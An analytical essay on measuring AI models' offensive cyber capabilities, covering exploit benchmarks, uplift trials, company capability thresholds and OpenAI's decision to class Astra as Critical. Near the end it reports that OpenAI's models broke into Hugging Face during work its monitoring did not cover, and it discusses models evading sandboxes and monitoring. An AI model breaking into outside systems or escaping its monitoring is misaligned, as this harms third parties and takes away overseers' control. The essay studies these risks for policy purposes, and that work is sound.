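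Stealth is the least measured of these qualities. Neither AISI's "The Last Ones" nor FrontierCyber currently requires a model to avoid triggering alerts, although Irregular lists stealth challenges as a possible extension to FrontierCyber.

### What a better success rate is worth

Reliability and stealth affect each other. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a company's network on each independent attempt. If nobody is watching, as on AISI's undefended ranges, the model has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

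Now suppose the company's defenders notice half of all failed attempts, and that noticing one lets them shut the attacker out for good. Call the attacker's chance of ever getting in S. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, it fails and nobody notices, which puts the attacker back at the start with the same chance S. So S = 0.3 + 0.35S, and therefore

S = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%.

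A better model that raises the success rate per attempt from 30% to 60% makes almost no difference on the unwatched network, where at least one of ten attempts was already nearly certain to succeed. On the watched network, it raises the overall chance of success from 46% to 0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%.

| Failed attempts that defenders notice | 30% success per attempt | 60% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
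| None (ten attempts) | 97% | 99.99% |
| A quarter | 63% | 86% |
| Half | 46% | 75% |
| All | 30% | 60% |

Better stealth helps the attacker too. If a model still succeeds on 30% of attempts but defenders notice only a quarter of its failures, the attacker gets in 63% of the time instead of 46%. A pass-or-fail test comes close to describing the risk only in the first row. Even there, the attacker needs an average of 1.7 attempts per success with the better model instead of 3.3, which halves the cost per success if each attempt costs the same.

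Assuming that attempts are independent overstates an attacker's chance of succeeding over repeated attempts. If GPT-5.5's runs had been independent, with a 32% chance at every task on Liu and colleagues' networks, it would have completed about 68% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but it completed 44%. Some tasks were evidently beyond it however often it tried. At the extreme, a model that always breaks into 30% of networks and never into the rest averages 30%, but ten attempts on the same network are no better than one. Testers have to publish results for each task as well as the average to distinguish such a model from one with a 30% chance on every network.

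### Credit for getting part of the way

Testers also have to decide what to do with a model that gets most of the way to an exploit and then stops. ExploitBench gives partial credit. Its 16 steps fall into five tiers, and Lee and Brumley counted the flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier. These are some of their results from the plain set-up, with the last tier narrowed to its final step:

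| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-or-nothing scoring would give the last five models in the table zero, even though they stopped in different places. Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 could trigger some of the flaws but not use them to gain any control, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped at the sandbox. The models often stopped with many of their turns unused, so a lack of turns does not seem to explain why they got no further. A government or developer that wants early warning needs to be able to distinguish a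 model that has reached the last barrier from one that has barely started.

Wang and colleagues give no partial credit in ExploitGym. A model succeeds only if it runs code that it should not be able to run, and an AI judge confirms that it used the flaw it was given. Every success is therefore a working exploit, which makes the score easier to interpret than one that includes partial credit. On OpenAI's version of the ExploitBench score, for example, a model can get 50% by completing eight of the 16 steps on every flaw, which gives an attacker nothing that works, or by gaining full control with half of the flaws and achieving nothing with the rest.

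However, all-or-nothing scores can also leave out successful attacks. Mythos Preview captured the hidden value on 226 of the ExploitGym tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. Wang and colleagues counted only 157 and 120 of these, mostly because the models had exploited a flaw other than the one they were given. That rule makes sense for comparing how well models exploit a given flaw, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked. The two models were almost level when any flaw counted.

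FrontierCyber uses both approaches. Irregular counts a challenge as solved only when the model reaches the goal, but separately records partial progress, such as a real flaw that the model found but could not fully exploit. The drawback is that experts have to judge some of the partial results.

### The case for asking "how well?", and its weaknesses

Recording only whether a model can solve any challenges at each difficulty level can hide most of the difference between two models. On FrontierCyber, Sol and Astra both solved some Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and neither solved an Elite one. But Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, at about a third of the cost per success.

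Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains why that difference could matter outside a test. Skilled attackers are scarce, which protects many organisations without their realising it. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, because the experts have more valuable targets. A model could change this without carrying out a whole attack. If it does the slowest expert steps quickly, a person can do the rest and attack many more companies. Tests that score only complete, unaided attacks would not measure this kind of help.

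I see no problem with this argument's arithmetic, but the argument depends on how much of an attacker's total cost those steps make up.

If attackers still need skilled people to choose targets, avoid detection and turn access into money, cheaper exploits will increase the number of attacks less than one would expect from the test results.

Different measures of quality can also give conflicting results. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on AISI's short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on its long simulated attacks. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had more successes than GPT-5.5 overall, but against the Linux kernel GPT-5.5 had 22 and Mythos Preview had 12. There is no agreed way to weigh one result against another, so a developer can emphasise whichever figure suits it.

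There is also no obvious point at which a model becomes too good. A developer would struggle to justify adding safeguards at an average success rate of 59% but not at 27%, or at $250 per exploit but not at $400. The cost per exploit also falls when a provider cuts its prices, even if the model stays the same.

Results are also hard to compare over time, especially on real systems. A flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. Irregular therefore warns against comparing a model tested in June with one tested in September, even on the same version of FrontierCyber.

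The most serious gap is in the human data. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. Wang and colleagues do not know how many of the 898 flaws in their study anyone could exploit, so they cannot compare the 157 successes with a known maximum. Irregular found that Astra avoids detection about as well as Sol did, but it reported no human score for evasion, so readers cannot tell whether 52% is better or worse than a professional would manage.

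## What test scores say about real attacks

A test score records what a model did to a target the testers chose, with tools they supplied. The harm the model could do elsewhere also depends on who uses it, what that person could do without it, and what they attack. CSIS describes an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes possible. The rungs include money, expertise, infrastructure and access, and attackers start with different ones in place. A model that writes exploits gives a foreign intelligence service a rung it already has. The same model might give a small-time fraudster the only missing rung, or the fraudster might still be stuck because they have no way to sell stolen medical records.

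### Why attackers may ignore a useful model

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make the fullest argument against treating scores as measures of risk. They point out that risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the damage. Benchmark designers identify a hazard when they choose a task. Scores also help in estimating frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. But scores don't show whether attackers have other reasons to use or ignore the model, or how much damage they would do with it.

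Lukošiūtė and Swanda estimate frequency by asking whether the model would make attacks cheaper, let attackers reach many more victims at once, work for people with little expertise, and get past defences at least as well as existing methods. They estimate damage by asking how capable and destructive the likely users are, whether the model makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

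Their main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models can write such messages cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If the loss of free domains affected phishing more than ChatGPT did, writing the messages was probably not what held attackers back. Some scammers may not want fluent emails. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that an obviously suspicious message saves a scammer time, because only the most susceptible people reply.

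The phishing figures don't show how many attacks succeeded or how much money they made, and if attackers were adopting AI slowly, the figures would also show no change at first, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They asked each model 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant in their daily work. The models agreed to answer at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as only moderate, because the models sped up known techniques for people who already knew what to ask. That rating is now out of date. They wrote that the risk would increase considerably if a freely available tool automated the later stages of a ransomware attack, and an open-weight model that can take over simulated networks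 comes much closer to this than anything they tested.

One objection to their approach is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so testers should measure as many as possible and treat the scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. They cite the decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a machine-learning system. The landmark paper on these has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of criminals using the mathematically optimised kind to cause harm. For hacking, the early-warning argument looks stronger now than when they wrote, because within a year models went from failing every expert-level task AISI gave them to doing much of the technical work in real intrusions.

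### Which expensive step becomes cheap

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose deciding which abilities to test by looking for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, money or skill. They argue that these stages have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups, and that the main danger of advanced models is that they could make the stages much faster, cheaper and easier.

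Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $6,000 to build the exploit. A model that cuts the cost of building exploits to a tenth would lower the total to $4,600. The same model, with the same test score, would lower the total only to $9,100 if the exploit had cost $1,000 and the attacker had spent the other $9,000 on choosing victims, staying hidden and moving the money.

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that use zero-days. To find the bottlenecks in these attacks, they studied records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They then chose tests aimed at those bottlenecks. Testers measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and whether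 it can repeat the work on many targets, then combine the results into a score for how far the model lowers the cost of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, which statisticians update as people's habits change.

The researchers tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded on about 6% of the work on exploiting vulnerabilities and 40% of the work on avoiding detection and attribution. They concluded that it could not give attackers any breakthrough capability.

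GPT-6 Astra had nearly the opposite pattern on Irregular's short challenges, where it was far better at exploitation than at evasion. The comparison is rough because Gemini attempted different challenges. But if building exploits used to be the bottleneck and staying hidden is becoming one, further gains in exploit scores will be less and less useful for estimating the resources a whole attack takes. The method depends on knowing which parts of an attack take the most resources, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are subjective and vary with the context.

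### What a model adds for a novice

**Uplift** is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other tools available. If 50% of novices complete a task with a model and 40% complete it without one, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Reporting only that half of novices succeeded "using AI" would leave out the 40% success rate without it.

AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial measuring how much AI models help people carry out cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) studied 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack. The tasks included operating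 in a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and using vulnerabilities.

Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them enough basic skill and motivation to get started.

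A result that isn't statistically significant may still reflect a real effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without. If roughly half of them completed the chain, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points either way, so a trial of this size could easily miss a real uplift of 18 points.

The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped while their safeguards were on, and they might help more without them.

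RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants with chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

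RAND's conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do this work is plausible, but the follow-up included no novices and no comparison group. The researchers also both switched to newer models and began letting them act for themselves, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had done to the target.

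Neither study measured what AI does for defenders. RAND warns that AI may be helping them too, and that offence-only tests leave this out. If a model lets an attacker build an exploit in an hour but also helps the clinic install the patch that morning, the attacker may gain nothing. AI has already sped up defensive work at Hugging Face, which used it after the July break-in to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

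Trials with people are also slow. By the time Aguirre and colleagues published their results in May 2026, agents could already solve the chains that their participants had failed to solve. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. One emerging solution is a standard library of tasks, which could make it quicker to repeat a trial with newer models.

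### How much skilled people add

A large hacking contest suggests that experts may gain more from AI than beginners do. Hack The Box, a security training company, ran the contest with 120 teams that used human-supervised AI agents and 958 teams that worked without them. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less-skilled teams had weaker results.

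This result may be compatible with RAND's trial, in which novices appeared to gain more than technical participants, because the two measured different things. RAND measured whether people could finish one fairly easy attack, while Hack The Box counted how many challenges a team completed. A model could plausibly help a beginner finish an easy attack and also help an expert work much faster. The contest is weaker evidence because teams registered with or without AI and were not assigned at random, so the elite teams that used agents may have been better to begin with.

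Security companies that tried Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in May 2026 also found that the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, Palo Alto Networks said it had found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, though that rate fell once the company taught the models about its systems. XBOW, which sells AI-driven penetration testing, found Mythos very strong at auditing source code but weaker at confirming that exploits worked. Cisco wrote that the models were confidently wrong often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". It got better results by telling them to make checkable claims and then check them.

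These companies sell security expertise, so they benefit if customers believe it's still necessary. Attackers may not need that expertise. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, told Axios that attackers already know how to exploit software and won't face the same learning curve.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It looked separately at building exploits and finding flaws.

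To measure exploit building, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which let it compare models that had taken different tests. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than expected from the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is three to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

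Some comparisons had shown little difference between the two models. Epoch found that some of these had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap appeared on harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch also adjusted for tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws could give an attacker full control in the main test. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the flaws that could be exploited this way, compared with 17% of all the flaws. Only one benchmark in the index is explicitly about defence, so the index can't show whether defenders gained as much as attackers.

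The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker, because every benchmark for finding them in source code was saturated. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations searching their software with Mythos Preview, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with the same model. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

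Results from curl, a heavily checked program, support Epoch's caution. curl is free software for transferring data, with billions of installations in phones, cars and servers. Its developers had already fixed two to three hundred bugs found in scans with earlier AI tools. In May, someone with access to Mythos scanned the code for them. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, described the results in a blog post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three.

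Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". But he said it might do better on other software, and he considered AI tools in general much better at finding flaws than traditional analysers.

The next release casts doubt on one possible explanation, that the earlier tools had left Mythos little to find. In June, curl published 18 vulnerabilities, a record for a single release, according to the release notes on Stenberg's site, daniel.haxx.se. SecurityWeek (2026) credits the AI platform of the company AISLE with six of the year's vulnerabilities. Unless the developers had fixed most of the 18 before the May scan, Mythos missed flaws that other people found around the same time. This was a single scan, though, and a second might have found more.

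In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanning service reported a much more serious flaw, only the third that curl had rated "high" since 2021. Stenberg called it one of the worst in a long time but thought a successful attack was unlikely. In November, the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

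Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, so these results can't establish how good Mythos is. They do show that counting findings can be misleading, since the single report in September mattered more than all 45 in November. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

### What the two sides disagree about

People who are alarmed by these results and people who are sceptical of them often accept the same scores but disagree about what has been holding attackers back. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will relieve it. If so, a model that does expert work cheaply is dangerous even if it needs some supervision, because one expert could supervise many copies.

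Sceptics can point out that a cheap new phishing tool was not followed by an obvious surge in attacks. They can add that RAND's targets had no active defence, whereas an attacker on a real network has to avoid detection and make money from the access. Those who are more alarmed can reply that many real systems are as poorly defended as the ones in the tests. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Claims about what models cannot help people do have also gone out of date quickly, as RAND's follow-up showed.

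Defenders could use the same models to find and fix those systems first, but this won't happen automatically. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that security must improve across society, and that AI can support this only with new incentives and better coordination.

There is strong evidence that models have become much better at building exploits, but only thin evidence that this lets more people complete attacks on defended networks. Researchers could improve that evidence with a new version of RAND's trial, in which a random half of a group of novices get agents and everyone attacks a network with active defenders. If the novices with agents succeeded much more often, the alarmed side would be right that skill was the main obstacle. If the defenders caught nearly everyone, the sceptics would be right that cheap exploits are not enough. Researchers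 could also settle whether newer models are better at finding flaws by giving an old and a new model the same code and budget, which would rule out spending as an explanation for any difference.

Records of real attacks would be more direct evidence. If a lack of expertise was limiting attackers, break-ins should become more common at small organisations that skilled attackers used to ignore. The increase should be clearest after November 2026, when anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. If the number of break-ins stays flat, either attackers have gained little or defenders have improved just as fast. Comparing organisations that install patches quickly with those that don't would help show which. If attackers are gaining and good defenders are keeping up, break-ins should rise mainly among those that patch slowly.

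## The point at which a company calls a model too capable

A developer has to decide what to do with a new model before there are records of real attacks that might show how dangerous it is. A **capability threshold** is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer promises to add stronger safeguards. A company might promise to encrypt a model's weights and let only vetted customers use it for security work if the model can break into a fully patched office network by itself. The company may then have to spend money or delay a product because of a test result.

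The strength of the promise depends on its wording and on who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI became the first company to test such a promise at the highest level of its own scale.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has two thresholds. High covers abilities that make an existing danger significantly worse. Critical covers abilities that create a new kind of danger with no close precedent. For cybersecurity, they amount to this:

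| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many hardened and critical real systems without human intervention; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal |
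| What OpenAI fears | Existing kinds of attack become more automated and more numerous | A single actor causes a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself |
| What OpenAI promises | Strong security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use | To halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for this level |

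A model is Critical if it meets either condition in that column. OpenAI can finish building a High model and then add protections against misuse before releasing it, but a Critical model needs protections during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

No test score triggers these duties automatically. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have crossed a threshold. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results are unclear, experts investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

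This leaves room for judgement, some of which is unavoidable because a fixed pass mark means little once a test is saturated, as happened to both of OpenAI's automated tests for High.

### What other companies have written down

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' thresholds as of January 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds some companies outside the forum, including Magic, which develops AI for programming. The table paraphrases the main cyber thresholds.

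| Company | What a model at the threshold could do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker material help to find valuable new flaws and automate exploits for them |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Take over a fully patched company network without human help; or exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; or run damaging fraud at scale |
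| Microsoft (its top level) | Give an unskilled attacker meaningful help to exploit major flaws; or let a well-resourced expert develop new ways to attack hardened targets |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's costs for finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less, among other tests |

Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest for outsiders to apply. It refers to expected harm, which is closer to what people care about than a list of skills, but it doesn't define how much harm is severe or how much help from the model is enough. OpenAI's Critical definition describes the skill in more detail but omits how likely anyone is to use it.

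Anthropic's wording comes from a version of its policy that it has since replaced. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic withdrew that commitment when it rewrote the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary, in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful developers carried on. Anthropic revised the new policy three times by the end of May. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with outside review. The older cyber wording would therefore not necessarily make Anthropic stop work today. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview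 from general release in April, after withdrawing the commitment, so a company can restrict a model without having promised to pause development.

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members have converged on two worries: that a model will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it will carry out whole attacks with nobody directing it. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign.

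The companies agree less than they appear to, because they have not defined key terms. Several thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement to interpret these words. It also found limited consensus on best practice in security, which makes "hardened" hard to define. Most of the thresholds concern unskilled attackers, although the forum points out that skilled, well-funded groups may be able to do the most harm. It is also unclear whether a threshold should count small amounts of help to thousands of novices or a large amount of help to one group.

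Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, are more critical. They argue that companies' thresholds typically aren't based on specific accounts of who would attack what, and are only weakly linked to evidence. Some companies have no cyber threshold. In the frameworks the researchers reviewed, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without saying when they would act on it.

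### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's models went from below High to Critical in less than a year. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). In December, OpenAI announced that it was preparing as though every new model might reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

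Six months later, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. This standard is cautious because it led OpenAI to act without proof that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

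The slowdown was partial. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Many other Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

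On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it considered Astra Critical, and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not say when the general version was coming. The phased release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with the strongest security abilities initially limited to a small group of testers.

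### The tests that informed the decision

The most direct published evidence for the decision comes from long tests that OpenAI's experts ran in a laboratory on real, widely used products. People who look for flaws with an AI agent usually steer it by pointing it at a promising part of the software, sharing ideas and redirecting it when it gets stuck. In these tests, the experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not offer knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of its research.

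Among other tests, Astra had to find and exploit zero-days in a browser and in the core of an operating system. It received a goal, the product's source code, working copies of the product and common research tools. It also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a task.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that got past the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names and reported the flaws to the products' maintainers.

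OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test differ slightly. On 1 September, it described an attack that combined several flaws, but the system card of 3 September describes an attack that used one of the flaws Astra had found. Either would be a serious result, but outsiders can't tell which account is right because the details are secret.

### Does the evidence fit the definition?

Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To meet either condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, a model must succeed against hardened targets. Both accounts can be right, depending on what "hardened" means.

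OpenAI counts the official release of a browser, with its normal protections on, as hardened. That is reasonable for a single product, and the release is a tougher target than the browser in Irregular's challenge, which had its sandbox turned off. But the laboratory test had no security team defending the browser, as a well-run company would. The operating-system attack started from an ordinary user account, which an intruder would first have had to get. If "hardened" describes a whole organisation's defences, the expert-led tests did not include a hardened target.

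Different testing methods may also explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of subagents and 41 hours on the browser. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, and its hardest set had only seven challenges. Irregular still judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, partly because Astra had found a zero-day in the latest release of a widely used database and exploited it to run commands on the server.

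"Many" is harder to satisfy. OpenAI has published the outcome of two expert-led tests but doesn't make clear whether there were others. Two successes in two tests would be strong evidence that Astra can do this to many products, while two in 20 would suggest that most well-protected products are still safe from it. OpenAI's other results suggest that Astra's ability is broad but has gaps, since it solved ten of 22 challenges based on components like those OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI also doesn't say what makes a system "critical", or how Astra's exploits cover "all severity levels".

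The phrase "without human intervention" fits the evidence better. People chose the targets and noticed that the first browser lacked some protections, but they gave Astra no technical help. A real attacker would have learned about the missing protections when the exploit failed on the public version. OpenAI used a weaker phrase in its September summary of the threshold, "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person at every fifth step would fit that phrase but not meet the definition.

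The published tests mainly cover finding and exploiting zero-days. There is much less evidence that Astra can devise a new kind of attack and carry it out from start to finish against a defended organisation. OpenAI didn't need that evidence, since either condition is enough.

OpenAI has shown that Astra can defeat some well-protected products by itself, but nobody outside the company can inspect the tests that would show whether there are many such products. Calling the model Critical was still a sensible precaution. A mistaken Critical label would inconvenience customers and delay a product, while a mistaken High label could leave a dangerous model too lightly guarded. OpenAI had its own reasons to favor either label, because a Critical label delays a product but also advertises how powerful it is.

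### "Can it" or "how well"?

OpenAI's Critical definition is mostly about whether a model can do something. It requires breadth ("many") and difficulty ("hardened"), but sets no success rate, cost or time limit.

Suppose one model needs 41 hours per attempt to break a hardened product and succeeds once in 50 attempts. It would average one success every 2,050 hours, or about 12 weeks of continuous running. Another model succeeds nearly every time within an hour. If both can do this to many products, both are Critical, although the second could break about 2,000 products in the time the first needs to break one.

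The High definition is closer to a measure of how well a model does offensive work. A model reaches High when it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and scale depends on cost, speed and reliability. Magic's threshold is more specific, requiring a tenfold fall in an expert's costs. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws that a team of experts would need a month or more to find, and does so for significantly less than black-market prices. Testers could compare a model with thresholds like these, but they would need reliable figures for what the work costs without AI, and those are scarce.

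The lack of degrees will matter more as models improve. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so a successor ten times cheaper and more reliable than Astra would get the same label. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the document again before any model became Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

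### Did OpenAI halt, and did it act in time?

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified suitable standards. In August, it stopped only the work that failed its new security requirements and let other work on Astra continue.

A strict reader could call this a broken promise, since development continued while OpenAI was still raising its standards. OpenAI could answer that it did not formally judge Astra to be Critical until 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards adequate. It could also answer that the framework requires extra protection during development for models that might become Critical, without clearly requiring a halt. Both answers are consistent with the framework's text, but they also mean that a company can avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards before it formally judges a model to be Critical.

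The argument that OpenAI acted too late relies largely on OpenAI's own account. Its models broke into Hugging Face before it announced anything about a Critical model, and Astra was not among the models that broke in. OpenAI had warned in its framework in 2025, under High, that models able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. Yet it acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other work in which models used tools. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but was not using them where its least-tested models worked.

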